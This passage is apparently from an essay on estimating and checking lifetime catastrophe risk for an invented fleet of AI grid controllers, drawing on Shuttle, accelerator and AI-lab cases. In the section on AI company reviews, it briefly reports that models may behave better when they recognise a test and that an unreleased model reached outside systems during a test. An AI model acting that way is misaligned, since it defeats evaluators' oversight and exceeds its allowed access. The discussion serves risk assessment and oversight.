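An example with 1,000 fleets, with the three rates in the same proportions, shows why. The 100 fleets with the worst rate would have about 135 catastrophes, but many of these would strike the same fleets, so only 74 fleets would have any. The other 900 would have about 12 catastrophes, nearly all in different fleets. That makes 147 catastrophes in 86 fleets. If all 1,000 fleets had the mean rate instead, the 147 catastrophes would be spread more evenly and would strike 137 fleets.

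The mean rate therefore gives the correct expected number of catastrophes, 0.147 per fleet, but misstates the chance of at least one. It also understates the chance of two or more, which is 3.9% with the three rates and 1.0% with the mean rate.

A regulator who wants to avoid any catastrophe needs the lifetime risk, 8.6%. But Bishop and colleagues point out that each accident may bring compensation claims or a recall, so a manufacturer or insurer may care more about the expected number of accidents. That number is calculated as if the fleet would keep running after a catastrophe. If the owner would shut it down, there can be at most one catastrophe, so the expected number equals the lifetime risk.

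Averaging too early can cause a much larger error for a protective system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the risk on the next demand is about 1.05%. They warn against compounding such a figure over a lifetime. Over 100 demands, compounding gives a risk of 65%, but the worst case consistent with the expert's belief is 5.8%. A system that always fails would do so on the first demand, so the other 99 add nothing to that 1% risk. A short test would also reveal such a system, so after 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case risk on the next one falls from 1.05% to 0.057%.

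### How slowly good news helps

The example fleet's record can't rule out the worst case so quickly, because even at that rate the fleet would have a catastrophe only once in 20 years on average. Suppose it runs for ten more years, or 500 site-years, without a catastrophe. The chance of such a run is 61% at the worst rate and at least 99% at the other two, so the weight of the worst case falls only from 10% to about 6.3%.

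The risk over the remaining 17 years is then 4.4%, down from 8.6%. About half of that drop comes from having less time left, since the risk over those 17 years would be 6.5% with the original weights. To bring the weight of the worst case down to 1%, the fleet would need about 2,400 clean site-years, which is 48 years of operation.

A catastrophe would change the estimate much faster. If one happened tomorrow, the weight of the worst case would rise from 10% to about 92%, because a catastrophe is much more likely at the worst-case rate than at the others.

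### Sites that share an unknown rate

All 50 sites have the same controller, and nobody knows the fleet's failure rate, so a catastrophe at one site is evidence that the rate is high everywhere. If the assessor knew the rate, a catastrophe at one site would not change the estimated risk at the others, leaving aside faults that strike several sites at once.

In the example fleet, each site has a 0.29% chance of a catastrophe over the next 27 years. If we learned that one site would have a catastrophe in that time, the estimate for each of the others would rise to 2.4%, about eight times as high. It would rise because we had learned something about the controller the sites share, not because a fault had spread between them.

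Because of this dependence, it is wrong to multiply the sites' chances of survival. That would give a 1 − (1 − 0.0029)⁵⁰, or 13.5%, chance of failure, which is too high by nearly as much as the figure from the mean rate. An insurer could instead underestimate its risk. It might cover all 50 sites in the hope that premiums from most of them would offset losses at a few, but in the worst case all of its premiums would be too low at once.

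### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the calculated number. They separate the two possibilities:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

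Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁶, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10⁻³. The total risk is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵, and roughly nine tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. Allowing for such a flaw matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. It would barely change a calculated risk of 10%.

Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to worry about. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the real error rate is probably higher.

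A risk estimate can go wrong in three places. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right but the model too narrow. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

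Their main case is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for the RHIC, an accelerator in New York State, put the risk from one exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years, although their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk.

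According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Arguments about AI are at least as open to error. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not enable serious cyber misuse. According to the paper, high confidence is likely to be very hard to reach for the individual claims, and harder still for a whole argument. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%.

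The example fleet's event tree gave a lifetime risk of 0.03% when its safeguards were independent. If there is a 10% chance that the tree is badly wrong and the true rate is 10⁻³, the risk over the remaining life is about 7.4%. The worst case in the table of three rates already represents this kind of error, so adding it again would count it twice.

### Objections to the correction

One objection to the correction is that it replaces a careful calculation with a guess, since nobody can measure the chance that an argument contains an unknown flaw, and the risk if it does is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that one can work backwards to find which values would make the risk acceptable. For the LHC, they use an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw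 would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They think anyone who relies on such a low figure should justify it.

The example fleet's operators can do the same. If a flaw in the estimate would mean a rate of 10⁻³, the chance of a flaw must be below about 1.3% to keep the risk from flaws alone under 1%. An operator who can't defend a chance that low can't show that the risk is under 1%, and can learn this without settling on a number. Leaving out the correction is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of a flaw is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that people making decisions about risk have to use probabilities that are often rough and contested, because doing nothing is also a choice.

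A mistake in the calculation could also have made the risk look too high. That possibility can offset the opposite one when the calculated risk is 30%, but not when it is one in a billion, because the true risk could then be much higher but only very slightly lower. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* adds that an unreliable argument should change our prior estimate less. If we are 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can lower our estimate of a risk by at most a factor of about a hundred, however small the number it produces. The essay makes an exception for cases like a lottery with a billion players, where each player's prior chance of winning is already one in a billion, so doubts about the lottery's rules give no reason to raise it.

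Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might be mistaken. In one of their examples, it raises a risk estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the original figure was right, the combined estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original.

### Combining estimates that share data

A second argument can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied a safety system supported by two arguments, one from testing and the other from a mathematical check of the software against its specification. In a plausible example, adding the mathematical check reduced the doubt about the system to a third.

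If the two arguments had been independent and each had left 10% doubt, multiplying those doubts would have given 1%. But if the specification is wrong, a dangerous system can pass the mathematical check, and the testers may also accept dangerous behaviour as correct. Littlewood and Wright also found cases where favourable results from a second argument lowered overall confidence, although they take no position on whether this would happen with real experts.

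Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n equally precise estimates, each pair with a correlation of ρ between their errors, are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates

With a correlation of 0.5, four estimates are worth 1.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above two. The correlation is usually hard to measure, and *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined result can be quite sensitive to the dependence between sources.

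In the example fleet, the near misses and the event tree give similar rates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rely on the fleet's own logs and on judgements about how often operators step in, so an event that nobody noticed would be missing from both. The assessor should not add the two rates together, because each estimates the same total. The assessor also should not count the clean record twice, once within an expert's opinion and again in a separate calculation. Here, double counting would give the worst case a weight of 8.7% instead of 10%. The error would be more serious with a long record or a large panel of experts who had all read the same report.

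It is safer to calculate the lifetime risk at each rate and then average the results than to average the logarithms of the rates, which is a common way to combine estimates as far apart as these three. With the same weights, averaging the logarithms gives a rate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a risk of 1.3% over the remaining life. This gives too little weight to the worst case, which adds 7.4 percentage points to the risk on its own, even with only a 10% chance of being true.

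### One number or a range

A single number is useful for comparing the fleet with its target, but it doesn't show the judgements behind it. If the worst case is given a weight of 1%, with the rest shared between the other two rates in the same proportions, the risk over the remaining life is 2.1%, and a weight of 30% raises it to 23%. An assessor who can't defend one weight should report the whole range of results.

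The fleet misses its 1% target at both ends of this range, so further debate about the weight would not change the decision. If the tolerable risk were 5%, the decision would depend on the weight, and the assessor should say so. Hellman uses a range in the same way. The estimated range of yearly risk of nuclear war would give a child born today a lifetime risk of 25% to 92%. That is far too wide for a forecast, but Hellman considers it precise enough to show that relying on nuclear deterrence indefinitely is too dangerous.

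Some ranges can mislead. The example fleet's assessor could truthfully claim 90% confidence that the risk over the remaining life is below 3%, because two of the three cases fall below that figure. A reader might then take 3% as a cautious upper limit, although the best single estimate is 8.6%. A range from 0.27% to 74% without weights would be just as unhelpful. A small table can show the three rates, their weights and the total, and readers who disagree with a weight can substitute their own.

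### What lowers the risk most

The table applies several changes to the example fleet's remaining life.

| Change (example fleet, invented) | Risk over the remaining life |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| A second, different controller at half the sites | up to 10.7% |
| Halve the two lower rates | 8.0% |
| Halve the number of sites | 5.5% |
| Halve the remaining life | 5.5% |
| Halve all three rates | 5.5% |
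| Add a safety device that keeps the worst rate to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% |

Halving the number of sites, their operating life or all the rates has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them together. The risk falls by less than half, and a fleet in the worst case would still have a 49% chance of a catastrophe. Improvements that work only when the controller is already fairly safe reduce the risk very little.

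The safety device helps most because it limits the damage if the main argument is wrong. Strigini calls the supporting argument for such a limit a "backup claim". An assessor might believe that a system fails once in 10 million operations and have separate grounds for saying that it fails no more than once in 10,000, whatever happens. The LHC's safety report had a similar structure. Its first argument was that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them easier to rule out from astronomical evidence. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

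Splitting the fleet between two controller designs with independent failure rates raises the chance that at least one design has the worst rate from 10% to 19%, which increases the risk of at least one catastrophe. But it lowers the chance that the whole fleet has the worst rate from 10% to 1%, and the chance of two or more catastrophes from 3.9% to 3.1%. Different AI models share many errors, so the real effects would probably be smaller. Variety is more valuable when a catastrophe requires both designs to fail together, as in a grid that can survive the loss of half its sites.

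None of these changes is enough by itself. At the present weights, the fleet would use up its 1% in just under two years. Adding the safety device and retiring the fleet after ten more years would bring the risk to 0.9%. Early retirement protects the public only if the replacement is safer, and a new controller would have no operating record and an unknown failure rate.

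## Checking an estimate before relying on it

A regulator or board member usually receives a lifetime-risk figure that somebody else calculated, with no means of redoing the work. Most of the errors described so far will come to light in response to five questions:

1. Which failure does the figure cover, over how much operation and in which configuration?
2. Which number determines the result, and where did it come from?
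3. What does the calculation treat as independent?
4. What operating record would have contradicted the claim?
5. Who checked it, and what were they able to see?

They are worth asking in this order, because there is little point in auditing the arithmetic of a figure for the wrong system.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in an appendix to the official 1986 report on the loss of Challenger. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA actually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two in 135 flights was 39% if the engineers were right and about one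 in a million if the managers were.

Both groups defined failure as the loss of the vehicle and its crew, but the Shuttle's configuration kept changing. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what they had learned since. They got roughly 1 in 10 for each flight up to Challenger and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. Even the engineers had underestimated the early Shuttle's risk by a factor of about ten. At 1 in 10, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. The recalculation could be somewhat pessimistic, since it implies 2.5 expected losses in the first 25 flights and there was one, but chance could easily explain that difference.

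The managers' figure had almost no data behind it. Feynman quotes a NASA document in which the Shuttle's probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Yet solid-fuel rockets like its boosters had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might bring this down to 1 in 100. A board member who had asked for the record of similar rockets would have seen that the managers' estimated failure rate was 4,000 times lower, and that they needed to justify the difference.

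The boosters also show how an assumption of independence can be wrong. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was meant to hold if the first leaked. But pressure at ignition could bend the joint enough to unseat the second ring, and cold made both rings stiff. In 1982, NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, but it kept flying the boosters. On a cold morning in January 1986, both rings in one joint failed.

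The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident did not settle whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk, because such a run was likely under both estimates (99.98% under the managers' and 79% under the engineers'). By the 3/T rule, it ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight. The near misses were more informative. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several of those flights, in one case a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Foam had also broken off the fuel tank on many flights before a piece made the hole in Columbia's wing. NASA would have found it harder to read these near misses as reassurance if it had written down in advance which events would count against its estimate.

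The low estimate of the space shuttle's failure risk came from NASA managers, who had a launch schedule to keep. Feynman suggested that they either wanted to protect NASA's funding or believed the figure because they were so out of touch with their engineers. An outside reviewer would have helped in either case.

### Testing the parts that can be tested

Nobody can check a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁵ against experience, but the estimate usually implies several other numbers that the assessor can check within a year. The assessor should write down these predictions and later compare them with what happened. OpenAI did this for its chatbot by predicting rates of misbehaviour before a release and measuring them afterwards.

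Suppose the assessor of the invented example fleet makes five forecasts for its fourth year:

| Event (example fleet, invented) | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned handovers | 27 | 33 |
| Dangerous commands that the limiter blocks | 10 | 14 |
| Storms that heat a transformer past 110°C | 5 | 8 |
| Mistakes in 300 emergency drills | 15 | 21 |
| Faulty sensors found at inspection | 20 | 26 |
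| Total | 77 | 102 |

Chance alone would produce each of these misses more than one time in 20. But all five forecasts were too low, which would happen only one time in 32 if each were equally likely to be too high or too low and the errors were independent. A total of 102 or more would occur about 0.4% of the time if the forecast total of 77 were right. A bad storm season could have raised several of the counts together, so the assessor should check for one before concluding that the forecasts were at fault.

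If the weather doesn't explain why the estimates were optimistic, the error matters more for the catastrophe rate than for any line in the table, because the fleet's event tree multiplies three numbers to get the rate for its main path to a catastrophe. If the true value of each is a third higher than the estimate, the true rate is about 2.4 times as high, and the tree's lifetime risk rises from 2.2% to about 5%.

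Failing a check is stronger evidence against an estimate than passing is for it, because an estimate can predict handovers perfectly and still omit the failure that destroys the plant. Reactor models used decades of good component data, but core damage was more frequent than they predicted.

### Expert judgement

Some inputs will have to come from experts. If someone simply asks them for a number in a meeting, the group tends to adopt the most senior person's figure. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent this. An organiser words each question precisely enough that an answer could turn out to be wrong, and each expert privately gives a best guess and a range. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their answers, again in private. It also helps to ask about one step in the failure, such as how often a faulty sensor still gives a normal-looking reading, because experts may have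 seen that happen, while none of them has seen the catastrophe itself.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight. Suppose an engineer gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions and six of the true values fall outside them. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, six or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time, so the engineer's other ranges are probably too narrow as well. This overconfidence is common. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, the true values fell outside people's 98% ranges about 40% of the time.

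Scoring forecasts against outcomes is a poor way to check very small probabilities. To check a claim of 1 in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 similar questions on which nothing happened. The Brier score, the usual scoring rule for forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 0 as a perfect score. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores 0.0000000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecast is 100 times the second.

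Studies of forecasters suggest that such figures are also unstable. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, chosen for an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In related surveys of the public, the median answer fell from a few percent to less than one in a million when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of other rare events. An expert's "1 in 100,000" may therefore depend more on the question's format than on the expert's knowledge. If a figure that small matters to a decision, the board should ask which larger probabilities multiply to give it and what evidence supports each.

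### What reviewers found at AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish claims about catastrophic risk, and outsiders review some of those claims. The claims concern general-purpose models, not grid or reactor controllers, but the reviews show what outside checking can find.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low. It gives likelihoods in words, calling it "very unlikely", for example, that the models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. That conclusion rests on four supporting claims, each that something is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, so a reader should check whether these four share a weakness. One possible shared weakness is that models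 may behave better when they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked Anthropic's claim that the risk was low as of July. They did so for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

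How long the reviewers' conclusion lasts depends on their reason for it. Good safeguards might still protect against the next model, but limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as soon as a more capable model arrives. METR and Anthropic both rate the risk as "low" instead of giving a probability, so nobody can add up their ratings over several years or compare them with a numerical limit.

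Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Other METR reviews found simpler problems. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk from AI automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

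For the November work, METR saw far more of Anthropic's data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not see it. A regulator in the readers' position would have to trust the reviewer or insist on seeing the evidence.

Some critics think trust in METR would be misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and holds no power over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR acknowledges the ties and says it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Its published criticisms show that it is willing to disagree, but so far it has disputed the evidence while accepting the conclusion. We don't yet know what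 would happen if it found a risk unacceptable.

OpenAI is building its own assurance around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. Its strongest models train with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

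The 35-second figure is useful, but it describes only one safeguard. To estimate risk from it, an assessor would also need to know how often a model will need stopping, how often the system will fail to stop it, and how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds.

### Safety arguments without a number

Some engineers think a safety argument is better without a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software does not corrode or wear out, and that it fails every time the same circumstances recur. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs. It works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter overflows. Another program can't handle February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault before failing on February 29, 2020.

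Civil aviation has a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, but DO-178C, its standard for airborne software, warns against deriving a software failure rate from the rigour of the development process. It calls instead for evidence of how the developers built and checked the program. A number can also make a guess seem authoritative, as NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of Shuttle failure did.

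Daniels and Tudor reject the usual reply that probability is the right tool because we don't know when the fatal circumstances will arise. Their examples show that hours of operation can be a bad measure of exposure, since none of the 35,040 hours fell on a February 29. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow estimate, but an assessor could still allow for such faults with a wider one.

Leaving out the number also causes problems. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because they aren't meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. An owner of fifty sites can't calculate the total risk from fifty arguments that each site is "acceptably safe". According to the MIRI essay, companies in mature industries routinely estimate residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards, for their decision-makers, but its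 author knew of no major AI lab that had published such an estimate. Numbers also make disagreement visible. Feynman could compare the estimates of NASA's managers and engineers, which differed by a factor of 1,000, but he couldn't have done so if both groups had only called the risk "low".

All five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. For the example fleet, a fixed requirement might be that the controller can never switch off the limiter. A breach would be unacceptable however low the estimated risk. The safety case would explain why the requirement holds, and the risk model would cover what can still go wrong.

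### From an uncertain figure to a decision

A board can approve as much operation as the evidence supports, instead of either approving the example fleet for 30 years or banning it. Spread evenly over 30 years, the fleet's 1% target allows a risk of about 0.033% a year. With the three possible rates and weights used earlier, the average is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ catastrophes per site-year, so the first year's allowance covers three sites. Adding the safety device that keeps the worst rate to 10⁻⁴ lowers the average to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the allowance then covers 17. This is staged deployment, with the size of each stage set by the estimated risk. The drawback is that 17 sites produce evidence only a third as fast as 50, so more of it has to come from tests and drills.

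Permission should also expire, so that the system stops unless the operator makes the case for it again. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once every 12 months and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially. A review is weaker than an expiry date because the system keeps running if the review is late or inconclusive. Any of the changes that call for a new estimate should end permission early.

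The conditions for suspension need to be in writing before anyone has a reason to argue with them. For the example fleet, one condition could be any near miss that scores 10⁻³ or more, since a score of 10⁻³ equals three years of the allowance. Two near misses of that size occurred in the first 150 site-years, so a 17-site fleet would meet this condition about once every four years. The operator can decide in advance whether it can accept suspensions that often. Other conditions might be a second year of forecasts that all prove too optimistic, or an update that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

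AI companies can stop work, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). But OpenAI itself decided whether to stop and when to resume. A company can also withdraw its own conditions for stopping. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. For a power grid or a reactor, the regulator should control the conditions for stopping, and only the regulator should be able to lift a suspension.

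Nobody will suspend a controller if the lights go out when it stops, so the fallback has to work. It might be an older control system, a simple fixed setting or a trained crew. Because it is idle most of the time, it can break without anyone noticing. If each test reveals any fault and the operator repairs it at once, the chance that the fallback is broken at a random moment is roughly:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

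A fallback that breaks once every ten years is out of order about 5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% of the time with monthly ones. The tests should include stopping the controller at every site at once, because a fault in the shared model would require that. The fallback also has its own catastrophe rate. If that rate is higher than the controller's, a long suspension would add to the risk, so the board needs estimates of both rates before it decides how long a suspension should last.
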